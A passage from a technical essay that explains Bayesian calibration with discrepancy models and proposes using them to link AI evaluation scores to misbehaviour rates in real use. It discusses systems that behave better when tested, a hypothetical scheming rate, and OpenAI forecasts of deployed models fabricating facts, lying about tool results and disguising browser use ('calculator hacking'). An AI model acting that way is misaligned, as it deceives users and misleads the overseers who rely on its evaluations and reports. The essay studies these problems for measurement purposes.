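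Confounding does much less harm to predictions between measurements. Suppose someone measures the machine without noise at x = 1 and x = 2 and wants its output at 1.5. As a crude substitute for the Gaussian process, take the discrepancy halfway between its two measured values. With β = 0.50, the line gives 0.750 and the discrepancy adds 0.150, for a total of 0.900. With β = 0.65, the line gives 0.975 and the discrepancy subtracts 0.075, which again makes 0.900. At x = 6, far from any measurement, suppose that the estimated discrepancy has returned to its prior mean of zero, so that only the line is left:

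| β | Prediction at x = 1.5 | Prediction at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.900 | 3.00 |
| 0.57 | 0.900 | 3.42 |
| 0.65 | 0.900 | 3.90 |
| Real machine | 0.907 | 3.00 |

The true efficiency gives the worst prediction at x = 6, because friction reduces the work by 0.9 units there and the corrected simulator no longer allows for it. An efficiency of 0.50 predicts the output at x = 6 exactly, but only by coincidence. At x = 10 it would predict 5.00, and the real output is 4.33. Extrapolation therefore requires more than the right parameter. It also requires knowing how the discrepancy behaves outside the measured range, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging". In his analysis with the vague prior, the prediction at x = 6 was still acceptable, but predictions got worse further out.

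Leaving out the discrepancy makes interpolation unreliable too. With 91 measurements at x values between 0.1 and 4, O'Hagan's fitted line predicts 0.857 at x = 1.5, and the line's standard deviation there is 0.018. The real output is almost three standard deviations higher.

Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, prove that the original model's predictions are consistent, meaning that they converge to the truth as measurements fill the region. For noise-free measurements **z** and a given θ, the prediction is

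η(x, θ) + **k**ᵀK⁻¹(**z** − **η**(θ))

where **η**(θ) lists the simulator's outputs at the measured points. This is the usual Gaussian process update, applied to the differences between measurements and simulator. Whatever θ is, the prediction matches reality at every measured point, so errors can arise only in the gaps, and the gaps shrink as measurements accumulate. Tuo and Wu bound the prediction error by the largest error that any permitted θ and length scale could produce, and show that even this goes to zero. It therefore doesn't matter where the posterior for θ settles. For noisy measurements they use the theory of smoothing splines to find how fast the predictions converge.

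The proof assumes a Matérn kernel with fixed smoothness, a fast simulator, and limits on θ and the kernel's parameters. The main practical restriction is that the measurements must fill the region. Ten measurements are enough to put a point in every tenth of the range of one input, but the same spacing across five inputs takes 100,000. The theorem therefore gives little assurance to an analyst with a dozen paired cases and several inputs, and it does not apply outside the region.

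O'Hagan's other example has an object that warms up in a hot medium and then cools along with it. The simulator for its temperature is θ₁t exp(−θ₂t), and the real temperature is 10t / (1 + t²/10)^1.5. He fitted the simulator without a discrepancy term to 91 measurements from each of three periods (standard deviations in brackets):

| Period measured | Initial heating rate θ₁ | Highest temperature | Time of the peak |
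|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10.57 (0.11) | 19.42 (1.55) | 5.00 (0.47) |
| 0.2 to 2 | 11.11 (0.13) | 14.75 (0.38) | 3.61 (0.13) |
| 0.4 to 4 | 12.77 (0.19) | 11.85 (0.08) | 2.52 (0.04) |
| True value | 10 | 12.17 | 2.24 |

Only the longest measurement period includes the peak. It gives by far the best estimate of the highest temperature but the worst estimate of the heating rate. Measurements from the first moments give the best estimate of the heating rate, but the peak they predict is more than seven units too high and comes at over twice the correct time. An analyst who chose the period by how well the fit predicted the peak would therefore get the least accurate heating rate.

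### Redefining θ or restricting the discrepancy

Several statisticians have tried to remove the ambiguity. In *Efficient Calibration for Imperfect Computer Models* (2015), Tuo and Wu define θ as the value that makes the squared discrepancy as small as possible over the whole region:

θ_L2 = the θ that minimises ∫ [r(x) − η(x, θ)]² dx

The name L2 refers to this way of measuring a function's size. The analyst first estimates r from the measurements alone, by smooth regression, and then finds the θ that brings the simulator closest to that estimate. This target no longer depends on a kernel, but it does depend on the range of inputs considered. For the machine, it is about 0.565 for efforts between 0.1 and 4, and 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2. O'Hagan's regressions without a discrepancy term approached the same values. L2 calibration defines the best-fitting line as the right answer,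 so it still doesn't recover the machine's efficiency at low effort.

The method also has practical drawbacks. Gu and Wang object that it estimates r without the simulator, which contradicts the reason for having one, and that it can predict poorly when there are few measurements. Tuo (2017), in *Adjustments to Computer Models via Projected Kernel Calibration*, notes that the method gives a single estimate of θ without quantifying its uncertainty, and proposes a replacement.

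Matthew Plumlee's orthogonal Gaussian process, also from 2017, provides a full posterior for the same target. At the θ that minimises the L2 integral, the integral's derivative is zero, which means that

∫ [∂η(x, θ) / ∂θ] δ(x) dx = 0

Plumlee builds this condition into the prior for δ. If the simulator has the form g(x)θ, the ordinary kernel c becomes

c*(x, x′) = c(x, x′) − h(x)ᵀH⁻¹h(x′)

Here h(x) is the covariance between δ(x) and the integral of gδ, and H is the variance of that integral. The formula is the same Gaussian process update, with the integral treated as an observation equal to exactly zero. For the machine, g(x) = x, so the condition is ∫ xδ(x) dx = 0. The real friction loss is negative at every positive x and cannot satisfy this condition, so the prior excludes the true discrepancy. The analyst also has to calculate the integrals. Overstall and McGree add that, with nonlinear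 simulators, the condition can hold at a local minimum that is not the best θ.

Gu and Wang's own proposal, the scaled Gaussian process, is a compromise. Let Z = ∫ δ(x)² dx be the total squared discrepancy. An ordinary Gaussian process already implies a probability density for Z, and they multiply it by a function f that never increases:

new density of Z ∝ f(Z) × ordinary density of Z

A constant f leaves the ordinary process unchanged, while a steeply decreasing f moves θ towards the L2 value. The calibrated simulator then predicts fairly well even without its correction, which is what Gu and Wang mean by an interpretable θ. However, the scaling requires choosing another prior, and for the machine it favours the wrong slope even more strongly than the ordinary process does, because Z between 0 and 4 is 0.159 at the true efficiency but only 0.008 at the best-fitting slope.

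In practice, one approximates the integral for Z by a sum over a finite set of points. *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* (Yuchi, Grosskopf and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulator of nuclear binding energies and recommends spreading the points evenly, because the available data tend to cluster.

Modular fitting estimates the parts of the model in stages. One version starts with ordinary least squares,

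θ̂ = the θ that minimises Σ [zᵢ − η(xᵢ, θ)]²

and then fits a Gaussian process to the residuals zᵢ − η(xᵢ, θ̂). For the machine, the first stage would give a slope near 0.57 and the second would learn the small discrepancies that go with it. Another version, for slow simulators, fits the statistical approximation to the simulator first and keeps it fixed during calibration. Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, report that many analysts now do this, partly because it limits feedback between the parts of the model. Yuchi and colleagues warn that fitting in stages can bias predictions, and that it gives up the joint account of uncertainty. Gu and Wang add that least squares takes no account of how complicated the residuals are, so the second stage may be unable to capture them.

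The L2 definition, the orthogonal process and least squares all target the best-fitting slope, and the scaled process pulls the estimate towards it. That suits someone who wants a simulator that works well on its own. Only the conditions on friction pointed to 0.65, because they added information about the machine that the measurements lacked. Extra kinds of measurement can sometimes supply such information. *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* cites a 2012 study by Arendt and colleagues in which θ became easier to identify when they modelled several simulator outputs jointly.

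### Weakly identified kernels

Soleimani, Barbillon and colleagues (2026), in *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation*, found the same confounding in measurements of a falling basketball. Their simulator is the free-fall formula, whose parameters are the starting height and the acceleration due to gravity, and the main discrepancy is air drag. They fitted a mixture of two models, one with a discrepancy term and one without. In one analysis they estimated gravity freely and let the model use the discrepancy only where it exceeded 0.3. Because weaker gravity slows a fall much as drag does, the gravity estimate came out at 8.21 metres per second squared instead of 9.8, and the discrepancy term was then unnecessary.

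Plumlee's orthogonal kernel, applied to the basketball without the threshold, gave practically the same results as an ordinary kernel. This is only one dataset, but even a successful orthogonal fit would not have recovered the true gravity, because the effect of drag over time overlaps with the effect of gravity.

Besides θ, the analyst has to estimate the kernel's variance and length scale. Soleimani and colleagues tested whether these can be learned under unrealistically good conditions. They simulated 50 datasets of 45 points each and held the discrepancy δ at its true values during the fit. The estimates still varied widely, and datasets that gave a shorter length scale tended to give a smaller variance. When they fixed either parameter at its true value, the fit recovered the other accurately, which suggests that the fitting procedure was sound but the data could not separate the two.

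The exponential kernel they used shows why. The average squared difference between the discrepancies at two points a distance d apart is

2σ²(1 − exp(−d/ℓ)) ≈ 2σ²d/ℓ when d is small

Over short distances, then, only the ratio σ²/ℓ matters. A process with variance 1 and length scale 0.5 looks almost the same there as one with variance 0.5 and length scale 0.25. They differ over long distances, but a single discrepancy function contains few widely separated stretches to compare. The effect on the error bars depends on where one predicts:

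| Distance beyond the last exact measurement | Posterior variance if σ² = 1, ℓ = 0.5 | Posterior variance if σ² = 0.5, ℓ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.077 | 0.074 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The choice hardly matters close to the data, but further away one analyst would state almost twice the variance of the other, with little evidence in the data to favour either. Having many separate discrepancy functions helps, which is one advantage of estimating a shared correlation from 50 storms.

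Very short length scales cause a different problem. When Soleimani and colleagues set the length scale to a hundredth of the input range, the discrepancy became almost indistinguishable from measurement noise. Repeated measurements at the same input help separate the two. In the documentation for the mogp-emulator software package, the *Discussion* of how to assess model discrepancy describes a spot-welding experiment with ten repeats at each of 12 settings, and predicts quite precise estimates of both the noise and the kernel parameters. That seems optimistic for the kernel parameters, because repeats can at best reveal the discrepancy exactly at those 12 settings, fewer than the 45 at which Soleimani and colleagues knew it exactly.

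They also tested whether the model could find where a simulator goes wrong, using simulations in which the true discrepancy was zero for the first 20 points and positive or zero afterwards. Even with gravity fixed at its true value, the ordinary mixture used the discrepancy term almost everywhere and estimated a clearly positive error where there was none. Adding the threshold of 0.3 located the change sharply while gravity stayed fixed, but when they also estimated gravity, that estimate absorbed part of the error and the boundary blurred. A fitted discrepancy is therefore weak evidence about which inputs a simulator handles correctly, unless the analyst already knows θ.

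### Predicting behaviour and recovering a disposition

Collins and colleagues write that many still consider Kennedy and O'Hagan's framework "a gold standard for interpolative prediction", but that it has serious drawbacks when the main goal is to estimate the parameters. They add that the prior for the discrepancy can keep influencing the posterior for θ no matter how much data one collects, as it does for the machine.

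A discrepancy model can estimate how often an AI system breaks a rule in ordinary use on one kind of task, if similar kinds of task have both test results and records of use. This is interpolation, and it does not require identifying any hidden quantity. It is much harder to recover the system's true disposition to break rules, which tests and records both reflect imperfectly. The disposition would take the place of θ, and paired data alone could not separate it from the discrepancy. O'Hagan could recover the machine's efficiency because he knew that the simulator became exact as effort approached zero. An evaluator would need similar outside knowledge, such as a kind of task on which the test was certain to reveal the disposition without distortion.

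## Writing the model for AI evaluations and self-reports

The windstorm model estimates the true gust at a place from the simulated gust there and the readings of nearby stations. An AI version would estimate how often a system does something in ordinary use from its evaluation score and audits of similar tasks. No published study appears to have fitted a discrepancy model with separate structure and intensity terms to evaluations of language models, so the AI version is a proposal and its accuracy is unknown.

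Some published work is similar to this approach. *LABO* (2026), a method for deciding which experiments to run, uses Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation with a language model's predictions as the low-fidelity (less accurate) source and a single Gaussian process for their errors. It corrects predictions about experiments rather than about the language model's own behaviour. *MAST* (2026), an engineering method for combining low- and high-fidelity simulations, lets the discrepancy at a point depend on both the point's location and how well the low-fidelity model is calibrated there. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, name Gaussian processes over embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) as a way to link results on different prompts, but treat the prompts as independent to avoid the extra assumptions and heavier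 computation.

### Translating the terms

| Windstorm study | AI version | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Station | Category of task or behaviour | No map gives the distance between two categories |
| Simulated gust | Evaluation score or self-rating | The score comes from a limited number of runs, so it is noisy |
| True gust | Rate of the behaviour in use | The rate depends on which uses count |
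| Measured gust | Rate found by auditing records of use | The data are counts, not speeds |
| Storm | Model release | Releases come in order, and later ones often build on earlier ones |
| Measurement error | Grader error and sampling noise | The counts determine the sampling noise, but grader error may be systematic |
| Spatial discrepancy | Structure discrepancy over tasks | |
| Intensity bias | Error that depends on the score | |

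Epidemiologists already have a model with most of these features. *Combining data from multiple spatially referenced prevalence surveys* (Giorgi, Sesay and colleagues, 2013) maps malaria in Chikhwawa District, Malawi, using randomised surveys and a convenience survey. Convenience surveys are cheaper and gather data wherever it is easy to do so, such as at schools, markets or clinics, so they may reach an unrepresentative group (*Model-Based Geostatistics for Prevalence Mapping in Low-Resource Settings*, 2015). The 2013 paper uses one Gaussian process for the true prevalence and another for the convenience survey's bias, and links both to the number of positive tests at each place. The method requires at least one survey known to be unbiased, and in the AI version the audit has to fill that role.

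### The model in full

Take release j and task category s. Evaluators run m tests and find the behaviour in k of them. Auditors examine n cases of real use and find it in y of them. Then

k_js ~ Binomial(m_js, q_js)

y_js ~ Binomial(n_js, p_js)

logit(p_js) = β₀ + β₁x_js + g(x_js) + u(s) + r_j + e_js

Here q is the rate the evaluation would show after unlimited runs, p is the rate in use, and x is logit(q). The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, so x = ln(q / (1 − q)).

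The first two terms are the mean function. As in the windstorm study, their prior centres on β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 1, which initially assumes that the evaluation is right. The intensity term, g, is a Gaussian process over the score. For example, it could capture evaluation scores that understate a behaviour most when the scores are low. The structure term, u, is a Gaussian process over task categories. The release effect, r, shifts all the rates for one release together, perhaps because that release recognises tests unusually often. The last term, e, is a nugget for variation specific to one category in one release.

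The logit scale keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%, whereas adding ten percentage points to a rate of 95% would give 105%. A fixed discrepancy on the logit scale multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. If the rate is 10% in an evaluation and 20% in use, the factor is 2.25, which would also turn 2% into 4.4% and 60% into 77%. For rare behaviours, a log scale gives almost the same results and is easier to read. With β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 1, the discrepancy on the log scale is ln(p / q), so a doubling always gives a discrepancy of 0.69.

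Binomial counts matter most when the behaviour is rare. If auditors find no violations in 300 cases, the observed logit is minus infinity, and subtracting the score from it gives no usable discrepancy. Under the binomial model, the audit is still evidence that the rate is below 1%, because a true rate of 1% would produce no violations in 300 cases only about 5% of the time. The counts also separate sampling noise from the nugget, which Youngman and Stephenson could do only by judgement. However, the exact updating formula no longer applies, so Giorgi and colleagues had to approximate the likelihood by simulation.

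The model adds the structure and intensity terms, whereas Youngman and Stephenson multiplied their kernels. Adding them lets an error that recurs at a certain score inform the estimate for an unrelated task with the same score. An analyst who expects an error only in, say, coding tasks with high scores could add another process with a product kernel. The mean is a straight line because a quadratic and g would both be fitting the same curve.

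Youngman and Stephenson also set the covariance between storms to zero. Here, all releases share g and u, a strong assumption that lets audits of old releases correct the scores of a new one. Giorgi and colleagues offer a compromise for surveys taken at different times, in which the correlation between two prevalence maps, exp(−|t − t′| / ψ), decreases with the time between them. Applying this to g and u would give last month's release more influence than last year's.

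The mean needs more care for self-ratings. If evaluators ask a system in how many of 100 such tasks it would break a rule, the answer is a rate, and the line can start from a slope of 1. A rating of 6 out of 7 for "I follow rules carefully" does not correspond to any particular rate, so β₀ and β₁ have to come from paired data. Without such data, the raw rating cannot be used as an estimate of the rate. If a system gives itself 7 in every category, its ratings cannot help to distinguish one category from another, however many audits there are.

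### Distance between tasks

The structure term needs a kernel, which measures how similar two tasks are. One option is to embed the task descriptions and measure the distance between the embeddings. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Matérn kernel when it models a system's score as a Gaussian process over test questions. Where earlier models have answered the same questions, it instead calculates the covariance from those models' results, so two questions are close if models tend to pass or fail them together. This method needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to estimate a benchmark score to within 1%.

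ProEval is probably the published work closest to the model above, but it estimates the score on the full benchmark. Its kernels describe which scores are correlated, whereas a discrepancy model needs kernels that describe which errors are correlated, and the two patterns may be quite different. A request to delete files in a practice folder and a request to delete files on a company's server are nearly identical as text, yet a system might behave as tested in the first case and not in the second. Two kinds of task could also be hard for the same models even though the evaluation is accurate for one and badly wrong for the other. Estimating the covariance of the errors would require paired data from many releases.

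A taxonomy is cruder but easier to inspect. The analyst sorts tasks into families and assigns, say, a correlation of 0.6 within a family and 0.2 between families. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) combines the two approaches by clustering prompts according to their embeddings.

It might be better to rate each task on features that could plausibly cause a discrepancy, such as how artificial the setting looks, whether the tools are real and how much harm a mistake would do. Each feature would have its own length scale, and fitting the model could show which features matter. In principle, all of these choices can be tested by leaving out each audited category in turn, predicting its rate, and keeping the distance that predicts best. With a dozen audited categories, though, several distances would probably predict about equally well.

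### What "underlying behaviour" means

The rate at which an AI system breaks a rule depends on who is using it, for what, and with what software around it, whereas a storm's strongest gust at a given station has a definite value. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding (its prompt, memory and tools) and C is the context. They imagine two medical assistants with identical weights, which an evaluation of the weights alone cannot distinguish. One answers a question about a drug interaction directly, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies.

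An evaluation can also give the wrong rate for a behaviour if its mix of tasks differs from the mix in real use. Suppose a system breaks a rule in 10% of coding tasks and 30% of customer-service tasks, both in tests and in use. An evaluation with equal numbers of each gives a rate of 20%, but if 90% of real use is coding and the rest is customer service, the rate in use is 12%. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) corrects for this by reweighting scores to a stated distribution of uses. The reweighting assumes that behaviour on a given kind of task is the same in use as in testing, which a discrepancy model does not assume. NIST, the American standards agency, likewise warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can conflate different notions of performance.

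In the model above, underlying behaviour therefore means the proportion of cases that show the behaviour, over a stated distribution of uses and for a stated release and scaffolding. An auditor can estimate this proportion by sampling from those uses and counting the cases that show the behaviour.

The alternative is to treat underlying behaviour as a disposition, a property of the system that shows itself differently in different situations. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue for this view, partly because aggregate rates depend on the benchmark's mix of situations. They give each system a propensity, θ, such as its level of risk aversion, and each task a range of propensities that lead to success:

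P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b_low)) × σ(a(b_high − θ))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a controls how sharp the edges of the range are, and A makes the highest probability equal to 1. For example, a system might choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, so a system fails if it is either too cautious or too reckless.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice for AI suggests considering propensities. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and combining them with measures of capability predicted better than either did alone. But the held-out tasks were also tests, so a system that was cautious only when tested would get an estimate of θ that was consistent and predictive but misleading. Evaluators would still need evidence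 from use to learn the system's disposition in use, and they would again face the confounding between θ and the discrepancy.

### When the grader is biased too

A person, or more often another language model, has to decide whether each transcript shows the behaviour. Kher and colleagues note that if these decisions are partly random, the estimated rate describes the whole evaluation pipeline and not only the system under test. Systematic errors are worse, and the UK's AI Security Institute reports evidence that automated graders favour outputs from their own model family and can prefer longer outputs or a particular style. In the discrepancy model, favouritism towards a family would look like a release effect, and a preference for length could look like a structure discrepancy in tasks that produce long answers.

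Grader errors can distort the comparison between the evaluation and the audit even when the same grader scores both. Suppose the grader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of innocent cases, and the true violation rates are 1% in the evaluation and 4% in use. The grader then flags 0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.9% of evaluation cases and 5.5% of audited cases. The fourfold difference in true rates looks less than twofold because most of the flags in the evaluation are false alarms.

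The opposite can happen if real transcripts are harder to grade. Suppose the true rate is 1% in both settings, but the grader wrongly flags 2% of innocent tests and 5% of innocent real cases. It then flags 2.9% of the tests and 5.9% of the real cases, so the rate appears to double even though it is the same in both settings. The windstorm model has the same weakness if its weather stations are biased.

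Outside information can fix this. If people carefully check a sample of the grader's decisions, separately for tests and for real use, they can estimate the share c of violations that it catches and the share f of innocent cases that it flags. The corrected rate is

(flagged rate − f) / (c − f)

which gives back 4% for the real cases in the first example. The AI Security Institute proposes Bayesian models that assess the grader and the system at the same time. At low rates the correction depends heavily on f, so a small error in estimating false alarms can be larger than the rate itself.

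### How the prior divides an error

Suppose auditors have examined only coding tasks in one release. The evaluation found 20 violations in 200 runs, and the audit found 40 in 200 real cases. The measured discrepancy is 0.81 on the logit scale, with a sampling variance of about 0.09. Two analysts fix β₀ at 0 and β₁ at 1, leave out the nugget, and give the release effect a prior variance of 0.2. Analyst A expects errors to depend mainly on the task and gives the structure term a variance of 0.7 and the intensity term 0.1. Analyst B expects errors to depend mainly on the score and reverses the two variances.

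For an unrelated task in the same release with the same score, let the task correlation be 0.1 and the score correlation 1. Analyst A's covariance with the coding discrepancy is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37. The expected discrepancy is (0.37 / 1.09) × 0.81 = 0.28, which raises 10% to 13%. The same calculation gives the other predictions:

| Prediction | Score | Task correlation | Score correlation | Analyst A | Analyst B |
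|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, same release | 10% | 1 | 1 | 19% | 19% |
| Unrelated task, same score | 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 13% | 18% |
| Similar task, much lower score | 1% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Coding, next release | 10% | 1 | 1 | 17% | 17% |

The analysts agree about coding, where the audit measured the total discrepancy, but they disagree about the other tasks, and nothing in the audit favours either analyst. Auditors would have to examine similar tasks with different scores, and different tasks with similar scores, to separate the two explanations. They would also need more than one release to separate the release effect from both. Even the simplest version of the full model has eight unknown parameters, which a dozen audits would constrain poorly: two for the mean, a variance and a length scale for each Gaussian process, and variances for the release effect and the nugget.

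Without any paired data, the prior completely determines the structure and intensity terms. The evaluation counts inform q, and extra runs make it more precise, but they don't inform g, u or r. Both analysts would then return the raw scores as their central estimates, with error bars they chose themselves.

### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, reach a similar conclusion without Gaussian processes. Take a task and a behaviour that a grader scores from 0 to 1. Let P_T be the expected score when the task appears in test-like contexts, and P_D the expected score when it appears in contexts that resemble ordinary use. The Evaluation Differential is

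ED = P_T − P_D

The value for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. A negative value means that the behaviour is more common in use than in the evaluation, which would make the discrepancy positive. The definition keeps each task fixed and varies only its context, such as the system prompt, tools and formatting, so a different mix of tasks does not affect the value. The grader must treat both contexts alike, or a difference in grading would count as a difference in behaviour.

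An averaged score cannot reveal the differential. Suppose an evaluation uses test-like contexts for half its runs and use-like contexts for the other half, then reports one average. One system always shows the behaviour in test-like contexts and never in use-like ones, while another shows it half the time in both. Both systems average one half, but the differential is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. More runs would only make the estimate of that average more precise.

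Many evaluations contain only test-like contexts, which makes the problem worse. Two systems that each break a rule in 5% of tests get the same score, even if one breaks it in 5% of real cases and the other in 25%.

Vishwarupe and colleagues use those last numbers in a worked example about scheming, meaning covert action against the wishes of the people in charge. An evaluation finds a rate of 5%, and a developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, then

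P_D = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

and the claim is false, although the evaluation appeared to support it. The −20 is assumed. The example introduces it with the word "suppose", and it does not come from a measurement of any system.

Without paired data, a discrepancy model cannot determine the discrepancy, so its estimate of the rate in use depends on the prior. For example, the same score of 5% can be combined with a total discrepancy that has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale. Ignoring sampling noise in the score, the 95% interval for the rate in use runs from 0.7% to 27%, and the probability that the rate exceeds 10% is 23%. With the same evaluation data and a prior standard deviation of 2, that probability is 35%.

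To measure the differential, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose rerunning the same tasks in contexts built to resemble ordinary use. Where nobody can build a convincing context, for instance because the task exists only as a test, they would label the claim undetermined. They also want independent auditors to be able to contest the developer's view of what ordinary use looks like, because a developer deciding alone could choose contexts in which its system behaves well.

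## Forecasts checked against deployed models

The richest published paired data on AI evaluations and real use seem to come from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then counted how often they did.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation starts from real conversations with the model already in service. The researchers cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and the unreleased model writes the next reply. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, acts as the grader and decides whether the reply shows a given misbehaviour. The forecast is the share of replies that do. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies, which gives the observed rate.

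In the discrepancy model, the replayed conversations are the simulator and the real replies are reality. This simulator is unusually close to its target because its tasks come from real use in roughly the right proportions, and the same grader scores both sets of replies using the same instructions. The conversations also look much less like tests than ordinary evaluations do.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It excludes business customers, coding agents, conversations with attachments and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, so its rates describe ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing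 facts or misreporting what a tool returned.

The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April. The final GPT-5.4 forecasts therefore postdate the release, but the team could not have tuned them to the outcomes, which they first looked at on 21 April.

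### How close the forecasts came

The study made 60 forecasts, 20 for each of the three later models. The logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the announcement of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

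The correlation overstates how well the simulation forecasts, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4's observed rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, and any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate strongly with them. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes every rate stayed the same as under GPT-5.2.

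The size of the errors is a better guide. The log ratio, ln(observed rate / forecast rate), is the discrepancy on the log scale, so a correct forecast gives zero. The root mean square of the log ratios for GPT-5.4, calculated here from the published rates, is:

| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | All 20 categories | Without calculator hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2's observed rate | 0.76 | 0.73 |

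In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better forecast. With this category excluded, the simulation's forecasts are clearly more accurate than GPT-5.2's rates.

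Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the previous rate, and the result gave it no support (p = 0.66). Their test scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed counts. For a rare behaviour with observed rate q and forecast p, the penalty compared with a perfect forecast is approximately

q × (p/q − 1 − ln(p/q))

The part in brackets depends only on the ratio of forecast to observed rate, so an error by the same factor counts 100 times as much for a behaviour that is 100 times as common. Two common behaviours affected the test most, and their effects nearly cancelled. For fabricated facts, the observed rate was 322, and the previous rate (268) was closer than the simulation's forecast (127). For lying about tools, the observed rate was 207, and the simulation's forecast (198) was closer than the previous rate (65). Calculator hacking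 made up most of the remaining difference.

An earlier version of the analysis favoured the simulation, though not significantly. It contained a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the previous rate look like a much worse forecast than it was.

The simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the simulation, because selecting categories by how much they changed guarantees that the no-change forecast is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of the 11. Still, large changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about before release.

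For the direction of change, the study's main comparison is with Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI evaluation built from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. It covers nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 changes over the three releases:

| Size of the real change | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
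| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Challenging Prompts missed six large changes, three of them because its results were tied. No model produced any extremist content on those prompts, so the evaluation predicted no direction, and the study counted that as wrong. Failing to predict a direction is a weakness in an evaluation, but a different one from predicting the wrong direction. On the smaller changes, neither method was much better than chance.

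Simulation can also reveal misbehaviours that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found it by running an automated audit on a simulated deployment of that model. For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new type of misbehaviour. They calculated that they would probably have caught anything more common than 1 in 35,000 replies, assuming that the audit detects any behaviour that occurs at least ten times. They acknowledge that the evidence for this assumption is limited, since it consists of one relatively common behaviour found after the fact.

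### The two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from real use, for instance in the software that generates the replies or in what a web search returns. It can also fail because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate these, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed it on its own conversations. On the log scale the error splits exactly:

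ln(observed / forecast) = ln(observed / own replay) + ln(own replay / forecast)

Here "own replay" is the rate when GPT-5.4 regenerates replies in conversations that users had with GPT-5.4. The first term compares the same model in the same conversations, so it isolates the effect of the environment. The second term keeps the model and environment fixed and changes only the conversations. The two terms can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

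The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed.

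The split matters for a discrepancy model because the two errors can be measured at different times. OpenAI can measure the environment error before a release by replaying the deployed model's past conversations with that same model and comparing the new replies with the originals. It can't measure the error from changed conversations until people use the new model.

Tools are a harder part of the environment to reproduce. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to files and network services, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the evaluation is meant to forecast. The researchers instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge asked to pick the real continuation from one real and one simulated option initially chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.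 When the imitator was given the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the simulations look realistic, but two sessions can look equally real and still lead to different rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI also compared these rates directly and found that, with the same aids, the replayed rates for GPT-5.4 were just about within the error bars of the real ones.

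Conversations also drift while a single model is deployed. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also updating system prompts during those weeks, so changes in what people asked explain only part of the variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been better.

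### Public conversations instead of private ones

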